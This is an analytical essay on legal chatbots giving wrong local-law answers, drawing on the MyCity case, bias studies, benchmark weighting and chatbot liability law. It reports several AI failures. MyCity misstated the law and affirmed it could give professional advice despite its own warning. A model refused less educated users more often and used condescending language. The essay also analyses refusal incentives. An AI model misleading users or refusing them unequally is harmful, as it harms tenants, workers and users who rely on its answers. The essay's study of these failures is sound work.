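New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was telling businesses that illegal practices were allowed. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The Associated Press report *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) adds that the chatbot said employers could fire a worker for complaining about harassment or not disclosing a pregnancy.

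If an employer acts on an answer like this, the worker bears the cost. The employer saves money, at least until someone complains, so it has little reason to doubt the answer. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of the original investigation, notes that users could report errors through a feedback form. But the people with the most reason to complain were tenants and workers, who probably didn't know a chatbot was involved.

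The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. Even if the chatbot hadn't contradicted the warning, the warning would have protected tenants only if landlords followed it.

The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would take, but kept it online for almost two years after the first report. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The reporters found the errors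 by asking questions themselves, so their tests don't show how many landlords or employers acted on the answers.

### Who gets worse answers

Some users may get worse answers than others to the same question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each with a short description of an invented user. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the user had little education or wasn't a native English speaker. Accuracy dropped most for users with both traits. On science questions, GPT-4 showed no significant drop.

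Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was described as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of them. These models are now old, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions were stereotyped and may have exaggerated the effect.

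Later studies used more natural clues. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a question, for example about the user's legal rights or eligibility for a US benefit, to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. In some subject areas, the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 differed significantly between groups, such as Black and white users, on more than half of the questions. The models also recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants than for white ones. But the study measured only whether answers were consistent, so it doesn't show which group got more accurate answers about the law or benefits. The researchers also chose the legal questions on which the model was least certain, where small clues are most likely to change the answer. Some differences between users from different regions may be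 appropriate, if the model was inferring which place's law applied.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested how the fluency of English prompts affects the answers of 34 open models. A model translated real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of skill, and another model rated the answers. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the prompt mostly didn't carry over into the answer, but weak organisation and vocabulary did. Each aspect of fluency was scored from 1 to 4. A one-point improvement in a single aspect raised the answer's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the lowest score to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. The prompts were all for writing tasks, and the rating model's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55).

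*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well overall on engineering questions in Persian and English. Switching languages changed whether the answer was right on up to a fifth of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

Engineering answers are the same everywhere, and the equations look the same in both languages. Voting rules vary by place and are expressed in words, and the models did 16 points worse on them in Spanish. The language gap may therefore be closing first in subjects with plenty of text and last in subjects like local law. None of these studies tested how the user's fluency or education affects answers about local rules. Researchers could test this by asking about each state's deposit deadline in fluent and halting English, without describing the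 user, and checking the answers against the statutes.

### Is flawed help better than none?

Many people with a legal problem can't get a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to Owens and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report that eligible Americans fail to claim more than $228 billion in public benefits a year. For these people, the alternative to a chatbot that is sometimes wrong may be guessing or giving up.

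Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling Justice* (2026) quotes Demetrios Karis, who teaches design at Bentley University, as saying that keeping AI tools from people without lawyers "is like withholding life-saving medicine because it has potential side effects". The Independent reports that Lynn White, a Californian who was behind on payments for a mobile home, lost with a court-appointed lawyer and then appealed alone with help from ChatGPT and Perplexity. White overturned the eviction notice and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. People who use AI tools this way and lose are less likely to be in the news.

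The argument can hold even if the chatbot makes many errors. Suppose 100 tenants have a valid claim to their deposit, and without help 20 of them would pursue it. They all ask a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Of the 80 who get the right answer, half pursue the claim. The chatbot tells the other 20 that they have no claim, and they give up. Claims double from 20 to 40, so the tenants as a group are much better off. But if the errors fall at random, 4 of the 20 misinformed tenants would have pursued their claims without the chatbot, and they lose their deposits because of it.

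This reasoning doesn't cover people who never asked the chatbot anything. A tenant gains nothing when a landlord uses a chatbot and is wrongly told that refusing vouchers is legal. The reasoning also assumes that no better help is available at a similar cost, which isn't always true. A benefits applicant might do better if a caseworker used the chatbot and checked its sources.

Giving people information may not change what happens to them. In an Arizona trial, tenants received a link to an eviction website, without AI, where they could look up their case, explore possible defences and fill in court forms. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*, the link had no overall effect on whether tenants came to court or how their cases ended, but it made Hispanic tenants more likely to receive an eviction order.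 The trial is a reason not to assume that some help is always better than none, although subgroup results are often due to chance and a chatbot can do more than a website, such as answer follow-up questions.

The best evidence from court cases is mixed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings. People without a lawyer filed 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% after it. To see whether AI helped them, Cohen-Sasson looked for complaints with features typical of AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and certain favourite words. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of similar ones without those features. Plaintiffs who filed them won 6.4% of the cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4% for the others, but the 6.4% is only 3 wins in 47 cases.

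These results don't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use it, and the method detects a style of writing rather than AI use. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without AI to the people who filed only because AI made it possible, which matters most to the argument. As Cohen-Sasson points out, if more people file and the win rate stays the same, more people win. But the newcomers don't seem to be mainly the poorest, because the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

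A randomised trial could answer the question more directly. Stanford University (2026) describes a current trial of redesigned eviction notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents, though not of a chatbot. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) registers a trial with Los Angeles tenants that runs until the end of 2027. It will compare how many tenants respond to the case, lose by default or receive an eviction order. These measures would also suit a trial of chatbots, because they count tenants who never realise that a chatbot's answer was wrong.

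### Errors that courts catch and errors nobody reports

An invented case cited in court is relatively easy to catch. The opponent wants to find it, and the judge can look it up and record it in the decision. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such decisions from around the world. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the software company Vaquill AI. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out inventions that nobody caught.

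Many of the people caught citing nonexistent cases are laypeople. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 Canadian decisions that flagged such citations between January 2024 and March 2026. In 87 of them (78%), the person responsible had no lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), says people without lawyers also account for most of the US incidents.

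Curran and colleagues found that models misstate real laws far more often than they invent them, so the errors that courts catch are a poor guide to the ones that tenants encounter. If a model wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit, the landlord benefits from the mistake and has no reason to correct it. If the tenant then gives up, nothing is filed in court and the error goes unrecorded.

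Reports from users are therefore misleading unless the developer allows for how many errors each group notices:

estimated errors = reports / share of errors that people notice and report

Suppose lawyers notice and report half of the errors that affect them, while tenants notice and report 2%. If a developer receives 10 reports from lawyers and 4 from tenants, the reports imply 10/0.5 = 20 errors affecting lawyers and 4/0.02 = 200 affecting tenants. A developer who went by the number of reports would start with the lawyers' errors, although the tenants have ten times as many.

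A reporting rate as low as 2% is plausible. If one tenant in five ever learns the right rule, half of those remember that the wrong one came from a chatbot, and one in five of those reports it, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. The rate is probably close to zero for people who never asked a chatbot, such as the tenants affected by MyCity, because they don't know that one was involved.

Estimates from so few reports are rough. Even if the 2% reporting rate were exact, 4 reports would be compatible with anything from about 55 to 510 errors. If the real rate were 1%, the estimate would double to 400. A lack of reports would mean little, since at a 2% rate 50 errors have a 36% chance of producing none. The developer can't learn the reporting rate from the reports alone, so someone has to check a random sample of answers from each group and see how many of the errors in it users had reported.

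### Whether raters and graders know the law

The people who rate answers during training could catch errors before they reach users, but they would have to know the law or look it up. Even the two lawyers who marked answers for Curran and colleagues looked up each provision, and they still disagreed on some marks. The US Labor Department's specialists omitted 135 provisions from their survey of unemployment law. A rater without legal training who judges from memory would presumably do much worse.

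Such a rater could also make errors more common. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject give higher ratings to answers that match what they already believe. A Californian who remembers the 21-day deadline might prefer "21 days" to "14 days" in an answer about New York, and so train the model to confuse the two states. This is a conjecture, and no study has tested it on local rules.

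Developers also use models as graders, which cost less and can check far more answers. But a grader without the statute relies on its pretraining, so it is likely to be weak on the same rarely discussed laws as the model it grades. If both have learned California's deadline better than Wyoming's, the grader may approve a wrong answer about Wyoming because it would have given the same one. Giving the grader the current statute should help, although models sometimes misread a law even with the text. It is safer to leave the final grade to people with an answer key, as de la Fuente and colleagues did for voting rules.

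Little is publicly known about how well any of this works. Daniel Ho, one of the creators of LaborBench, says in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform and what mistakes they make. A developer could test its raters and graders by inserting answers with known errors, such as a 21-day deadline for New York, and counting how many they catch for each state. If they caught 60% of the errors about California but only 10% of those about Wyoming, training on their ratings would tend to widen the gap in the model's accuracy between the two states.

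## How oversight should weigh errors that fall on different people

A developer that knows its model's error rate for each state still has to decide how much an error in one state matters compared with an error in another. Most tests report the average over all questions, which implicitly weights each state by its number of questions. A state with 900 questions therefore has nine times as much influence on the average as a state with 100.

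Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 questions, 900 from a large state and 100 from a small one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the large state | 45 (5%) | 72 (8%) |
| Errors in the small state | 40 (40%) | 15 (15%) |
| Errors on all questions | 85 (8.5%) | 87 (8.7%) |
| Average of the two states' rates | 22.5% | 11.5% |

Model A wins by two errors if every question counts equally, but model B wins easily if the two states count equally. If each error in the small state counts w times as much as one in the large state, model A's total is 45 + 40w and model B's is 72 + 15w. The totals are equal when w = 27/25 = 1.08, so model B wins at any higher weight.

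The UK government calls a number like 1.08 a switching value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, its guide to assessing the costs and benefits of proposals, tells officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. Here the value is so close to 1 that almost any extra concern for the small state would change the decision.

A's overall lead of 2 errors is also small enough to be chance. If the two models' errors are independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 24 errors in either direction. B's 25-point lead in the small state has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

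Averages can weight states differently. LaborBench has about 30 questions per state, so its plain average already gives Wyoming and California about the same weight. An average over the questions a chatbot's users ask would depend mostly on populous states. The same model could therefore score higher on one average than on the other.

### Counting places, or protecting the worst-served one

Several possible rules fit one formula, in which the model with the lowest L wins:

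L = Σⱼ wⱼ nⱼ eⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of questions about place j, eⱼ is the error rate there, and wⱼ is the weight on each error. If every weight is 1, L is the total number of errors.

Setting wⱼ = 1/nⱼ gives each jurisdiction equal weight. This suits a test of whether a model knows every state's law, and it stops a developer from improving its score by working only on California. But one error in the small state counts as much as nine in the large one, which is hard to justify to the large state's tenants. The result also depends on how countries are divided into jurisdictions, since the United States would have 50 shares while England and Wales together would have one.

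Another rule looks only at the place with the highest error rate:

L = maxⱼ eⱼ

B wins again, with 15% against 40%. But this rule puts no limit on how much other people may lose. Suppose model C is wrong on 14% of questions in both states. It beats B under the worst-group rule because it makes one fewer error in the small state, even though it makes 54 more in the large one. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes such rules as increasing the harm to other groups only when necessary, and here the 54 extra errors may well be necessary to avoid one in the small state.

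Some fairness rules, such as minimising the gap in error rates between states, can reward a developer for making everyone worse off, an effect known as levelling down. B's gap is 7 points, so under that rule a model that was wrong on 20% of questions in both states would beat B with a gap of zero. The worst-group rule can't reward this change, because the highest error rate would rise from 15% to 20%.

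*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes "levelling up" with minimum standards for each group. For local rules, this could mean setting a maximum error rate, t, for every state and choosing the model with the fewest total errors among those that stay within it. If t is 20%, model A is excluded, and B is chosen over C because it makes 87 errors rather than 140. This is probably the best simple rule for choosing a model, since it protects the small state without ignoring the large one. However, someone still has to choose t, and the rule doesn't help if no model can meet it.

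### Severity and reversibility

These rules treat all errors within a state as equally bad. A Californian who asks for a deposit back a week early can apologise, while a voter who misses a deadline can't vote later. To allow for this, a developer can put the weight on each error instead of each place:

L = Σᵢ sᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the loss if nobody corrects error i, and rᵢ is the share of the loss that people in that situation recover on average. Suppose two kinds of error each put a $1,500 deposit at risk. After the first, tenants can still claim the money later and half of them do, so each error costs $750. After the second, the last date for a claim has passed, and each error costs the full $1,500.

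A lost vote has no obvious price, but a switching value can help too. Suppose a change to a model would prevent 10 lost votes and cost tenants another $6,000 in deposits. The change is worthwhile if a vote is worth more than $600. People who disagree about the exact value of a vote may still agree that it is above $600.

### Weights that rise as income falls

Losing $500 usually hurts a poor household more than a rich one. The Green Book therefore lets officials multiply each gain or loss by a weight that depends on the income of the group affected:

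wⱼ = (y / yⱼ)^1.3

where y is the national median household income and yⱼ is the group's median, both adjusted for the size and make-up of households. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.46, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.41. Officials must show the weighted results next to the unweighted ones.

Income weights can change which errors a developer fixes first. Suppose one error costs a tenant with twice the median income a $2,000 deposit, and another costs a tenant with half the median income a $500 deposit. Without weights, the first error counts four times as much as the second. With the Treasury's weights, the first counts as about $810 and the second as about $1,230. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends income weights as a way to overcome the bias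 of unweighted analysis against people with low incomes.

Without weights, a landlord's wrongful gain may cancel out the tenant's loss. The Green Book treats money that passes from one person to another with nothing given in return as a transfer, which leaves society as a whole no better or worse off. By that reasoning, a deposit that a landlord keeps unlawfully counts as no loss apart from the trouble it causes. With income weights, if the tenant has half the median income and the landlord twice the median, $1,000 that goes to the landlord wrongly counts as a net loss of about $2,060. A simpler correction is to leave out any gain that the law doesn't allow, which requires no information about income.

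The United States adopted a similar formula and then dropped it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, issued a new version of its guidance, Circular A-4, on 9 November 2023. Its exponent of 1.4 gives a weight of about 2.64 at half the median income. Agencies had to apply the new circular to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in early 2025. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the withdrawal to February, while Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates it to January.

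In the two-model example, if errors cost the same amount of money in both states, B would come out ahead under the Treasury's formula once the small state's median income was about 6% below the large state's. But a state's median income is a crude guide to who suffers from an error. Unemployment claimants and poor tenants in a rich state would get low weights. It would be better to estimate, for each subject, the income of the people who bear the errors, who may not be the users. For deposits, for example, that would mean estimating the income of tenants.

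### Being told wrongly that one has no right

A wrong answer can deny a right that a person has or promise one that doesn't exist. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman who was overpaid unemployment benefits that the state never lets people keep such money, she may repay it and never learn of the mistake. If it wrongly tells her that she qualifies to keep the money, she will lose time applying, but the agency will correct the error when it refuses her.

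A test can count the two separately and combine them as

L = kD + G

where D is the number of rights wrongly denied, G is the number wrongly promised, and k is how many times worse a denial is.

The choice of k could have changed the ranking of Westlaw and Lexis+ on LaborBench. The precision and recall that Afane and colleagues reported imply that Westlaw's tool missed about 38 provisions and wrongly reported about 382 for every 1,000 questions. Lexis+ missed about 298 and wrongly reported about 55. Lexis+ therefore made fewer errors in total, about 353 compared with 420. But if every provision gave claimants a right, Westlaw's errors would do less harm for any k above about 1.3. That threshold is only an illustration, because some provisions restrict claimants and the answer key was incomplete.

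A wrongful promise can also be the worse error. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she may stop paying rent, she could be evicted, and if it wrongly tells a noncitizen that he may vote in a federal election, he could break the law. A single k for all questions is therefore too crude. An answer key could instead record, for each question, what a person stands to lose from each kind of error.

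Testers should also judge an error's direction by how it affects the rights of the person who bears the error, whoever asked the question. A tester who thinks only of the user would mark "21 days" as a harmless, generous answer to a New York landlord, although a landlord who followed it would be withholding a deposit already due to the tenant.

### Three objections to weighting

One objection is that weights are political choices presented as arithmetic. Hammitt (2026) argues that people's wellbeing cannot be compared objectively, and that every method of estimating how the value of money changes with income needs strong assumptions. Weights must therefore be a matter of judgement. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023) warned in its comments on the US draft that a formula would gradually replace judgement and miss the details of individual regulations.

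The Treasury's own documents support Hammitt's point. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 for a quantity closely related to the exponent, and uses 1.0. At half the median income, an exponent of 1.0 gives a weight of 2.0, while 1.5 gives 2.8.

But a developer can't avoid the choice by taking an average, because counting every question equally is also a judgement about whose errors matter. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth concedes that the income cut-offs used in weighting are arbitrary, but argues that agreeing on them makes different analyses comparable. Publishing the error rates for each place would be more useful, because readers could then apply their own weights. In the two-model example, someone who wants a weight of 1.5 and someone who wants 9 can both see that they prefer B. If the switching value lies between the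 weights people favour, they have a real political disagreement, and a public body has a better claim to settle it than a developer does.

Small samples are a more practical problem. With 200 questions and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Rules based only on the worst group's error rate are especially sensitive to sampling error. If a model had a true error rate of 20% in all 50 states and testers asked 200 questions about each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 26%. With 30 questions per state, it would be about 36%. The developer might then spend months on a state where the model does no worse than elsewhere.

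Margins of error should appear next to the results, and a rule can take them into account. Suppose the ceiling is 20% and a model's observed error rate for a state is 17%, with a margin of about 5 points. The model passes if only the observed rate has to be below the ceiling, but fails if the whole range does, because the range extends to about 22%. The stricter rule favors residents when the result is uncertain. It also gives the developer a reason to test small states with more questions, which narrows the range.

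The remaining objection is that high weights on errors could make a model refuse more often to answer the people who most need answers. A model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(b + c), where b is the benefit of a right answer and c is the harm of a wrong one. Suppose b and c are equal, and a developer multiplies c by 2.46 for tenants on half the median income. The threshold rises from 50% to 71% for them and stays at 50% for tenants on the median income, so the model refuses the poorer tenants more often.

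This happens only because the developer has weighted the harm and forgotten the benefit. If $500 matters 2.46 times as much to a poor tenant, then winning it back matters 2.46 times as much too. The weight cancels:

wc / (wb + wc) = c / (b + c)

Income weights are therefore a reason to fix some errors before others, but not to refuse more often. Irreversible harm can be a reason to refuse more often, because it makes a wrong answer more harmful without making a right one more helpful. Even then, the test should count a refusal as a loss if the person has nobody else to ask. Otherwise a developer can lower L by making its model answer fewer questions.

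### Sampling and answer keys

Applying any of these rules requires an error rate for each place, so the test must include enough questions from small places. If a developer samples 1,000 questions in proportion to use, the small state gets 100, and model B's error rate there has a margin of 7.0 points. With 500 questions from each state, that margin falls to 3.1 points, while the margin for the large state rises only from 1.8 to 2.4. The developer can still calculate the ordinary average by giving the large state's rate nine times the weight of the small state's.

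Testing below the state level quickly becomes expensive. *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article in PNAS by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, contrasts law with medicine. A chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in Palo Alto also shows it in Tuscaloosa, but the answer to a question about eviction may differ between counties and from year to year. A full test might have to cover every county every year. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so even 30 questions for each would mean marking over 90,000 answers. A cheaper plan would test state rules in every state, test local rules in a random group of counties and cities each year, and add places that have just changed their law.

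According to *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), many existing evaluations of legal AI have poor answer keys, often because their designers failed to involve legal experts properly. For local rules, the expert also needs local knowledge. A housing lawyer in New York City is much more likely than one in Chicago to ask whether a flat is rent-stabilized. Kuzma lists other things a legal conclusion depends on, including which authority outranks another, who has the burden of proof and whether the rule was in force at the time. If the answer key records these, a later checker can see why an answer was right and when it stopped being right.

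The questions should also come from people without legal training. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that the best-known legal benchmarks use inputs already prepared as a lawyer would prepare them. High scores may indicate how well a model serves lawyers, but nobody has established what they mean for people without a lawyer.

Models and laws both change too fast for a single test to be enough. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a recommendation for a "living benchmark" that testers rerun every quarter to keep pace with new models. Quarterly tests would also have caught New York's November 2025 change to its deposit law within about three months, if somebody had updated the answer key.

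### Publishing results and collecting reports

Guha and colleagues expect companies that sell legal AI to prefer overall figures to results for subgroups, which could expose weaknesses. They give a medical example of what an overall figure can hide. A model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, whose condition was still untreated and could kill them.

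A useful table for local rules would have a row for each state showing the number of questions, the date, the share of vague answers, the rights wrongly denied and wrongly promised, and the margins. Publishing the questions too would let others check the work, but developers might train on them, deliberately or not. One compromise is to publish a small sample and keep the rest private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested facial recognition systems since 1994, using private data to make cheating harder.

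Test questions cover only the problems that testers thought of, so developers also need reports of harm. MyCity has a feedback form for users, but a better channel would also accept reports from people who never saw the conversation. A tenant could report the place, the date, what the landlord claimed and, if known, which chatbot the landlord used. The developer or a public body could then ask the model about the claim, compare its answer with the statute, and add the question to the next test.

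Legal aid offices and court help desks would be good sources of such reports, because they may hear the same false claim from tenants of several different landlords. Some people will blame a chatbot for a landlord's own mistake, and many errors will go unreported. But a single report can reveal a kind of error that no tester had looked for.

### Who should do the testing

Guha and colleagues argue that legal AI isn't "legible", meaning that the public can't find out how well its commonly used systems perform. When Magesh and colleagues reported a 33% hallucination rate for Westlaw's tool, its owner, Thomson Reuters, replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. The company hasn't published its test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether they were easier or more realistic than the researchers'. Magesh and colleagues add that if only wealthy organisations can test these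 tools, promises that AI will widen access to justice may be overstated.

*There is no free benchmark* discusses who could supply the missing tests. Developers have the money and skill but want to look good. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools but may keep the results private for competitive advantage. Academics are more independent but often lack money and access, and journals reward new tests more than repeated runs of old ones. Public bodies have the right mandate but little technical expertise. As Guha told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, "someone has to do the benchmarking", and whoever does it has particular incentives and limits.

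The paper therefore recommends a different arrangement for each budget. With the largest budget, an independent institution such as a large foundation or NIST could run the tests itself every year. With about a tenth of that money, a coordinating body could organise a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the procedure, law firms pay and mark answers, and developers give technical help. With about a hundredth, the money would be best spent on grants for narrow tests of tools that people without lawyers use.

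For local rules, the cheapest arrangement, a grant to a university and a network of legal aid offices, looks the most promising. It could cover deposit, eviction and benefits rules in all 50 states, and the main chatbots are open to anyone, unlike most products for lawyers. A consortium that depends on law firms would tend to test the work those firms do, and few of them earn much from deposit disputes. Guha and colleagues doubt that a federal body could develop good tests for state law. Testing the public chatbots first is also a form of weighting, which Guha and colleagues justify by arguing that ordinary users can't evaluate the tools themselves and that bad answers could harm vulnerable people.

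### What current law requires

No general rule in the United States settles who pays when a chatbot gives harmful advice. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* (2026) describes the question as largely unresolved. It also reports that in July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales identified "liability gaps", cases where an AI system causes harm but no person or company is responsible. The Air Canada decision is Canadian and concerned the airline's own customer.

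US states also restrict the practice of law to licensed people. In New York, practising without a licence can be a crime. These rules fit chatbots badly because they were made for people and rely on the same unclear line between information and advice as the AI companies' own policies. They also depend on who gives the advice, regardless of whether it is correct.

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists the administration of justice as a high-risk use, along with others such as recruitment and credit. Providers of these systems will have duties on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The justice category is aimed at tools for courts and similar bodies, so a general chatbot that answers a tenant's question would probably fall outside it.

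The high-risk duties don't apply yet anyway. Amendments published in July 2026 moved the date for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives earlier dates for the transparency duties in Article 50, 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones. These duties require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, which doesn't help a tenant judge whether a deadline is right.

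### New York's chatbot bill

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make chatbot operators pay for some of these errors. As introduced, it would bar a "proprietor" from letting its chatbot give any substantive response, information or advice that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill covers law, medicine and several other professions. Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. Notifying users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the operator. Dechert, a law firm, considers the bill broader than similar laws that other states have passed or considered.

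The definition of a proprietor includes government entities, so it seems to cover a city that ran a chatbot like MyCity. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the definition excludes developers that only license their technology to someone else. A company that runs its own public chatbot would still be the operator. The bill lets "a person" sue, which might include a tenant harmed by a landlord's chatbot. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot or the landlord had caused the loss.

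A New York State Bar Association committee backed the bill in *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), citing chatbots' growing ability to produce the kind of detailed advice that professionals give. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill goes far beyond chatbots that pose as lawyers and would leave courts to guess where lawful information ends and unlicensed practice begins.

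The bill could also produce the refusals that critics of high weights worry about. Suppose an operator earns 5 cents from an answer, and a wrong answer leads to a $1,500 payment in one case out of 100, an expected cost of $15. The operator gains from answering only if the model is more than 99.7% likely to be right (15/15.05). A tenant whom a right answer helps as much as a wrong one hurts would want an answer whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The thresholds differ because the operator pays for wrong answers but gets almost none of the benefit of right ones, and a refusal costs it nothing.

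The bill has not passed. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) shows that it reached the Senate's floor calendar in February 2026 and that senators later amended its definitions. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that it went to the Rules Committee on 5 June. The two-year session ends this month, so the bill's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

A law could make errors visible without pushing operators towards refusals. Guha and colleagues mention that regulators could require companies to disclose their internal test results, or to run specific tests before they sell a product. They note that few rules apply to legal AI products, because regulators have focused on the lawyers and institutions that use them. For local rules, such a law could require companies to report results for each state and count vague answers separately, so a company could not improve its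 figures by refusing to answer.
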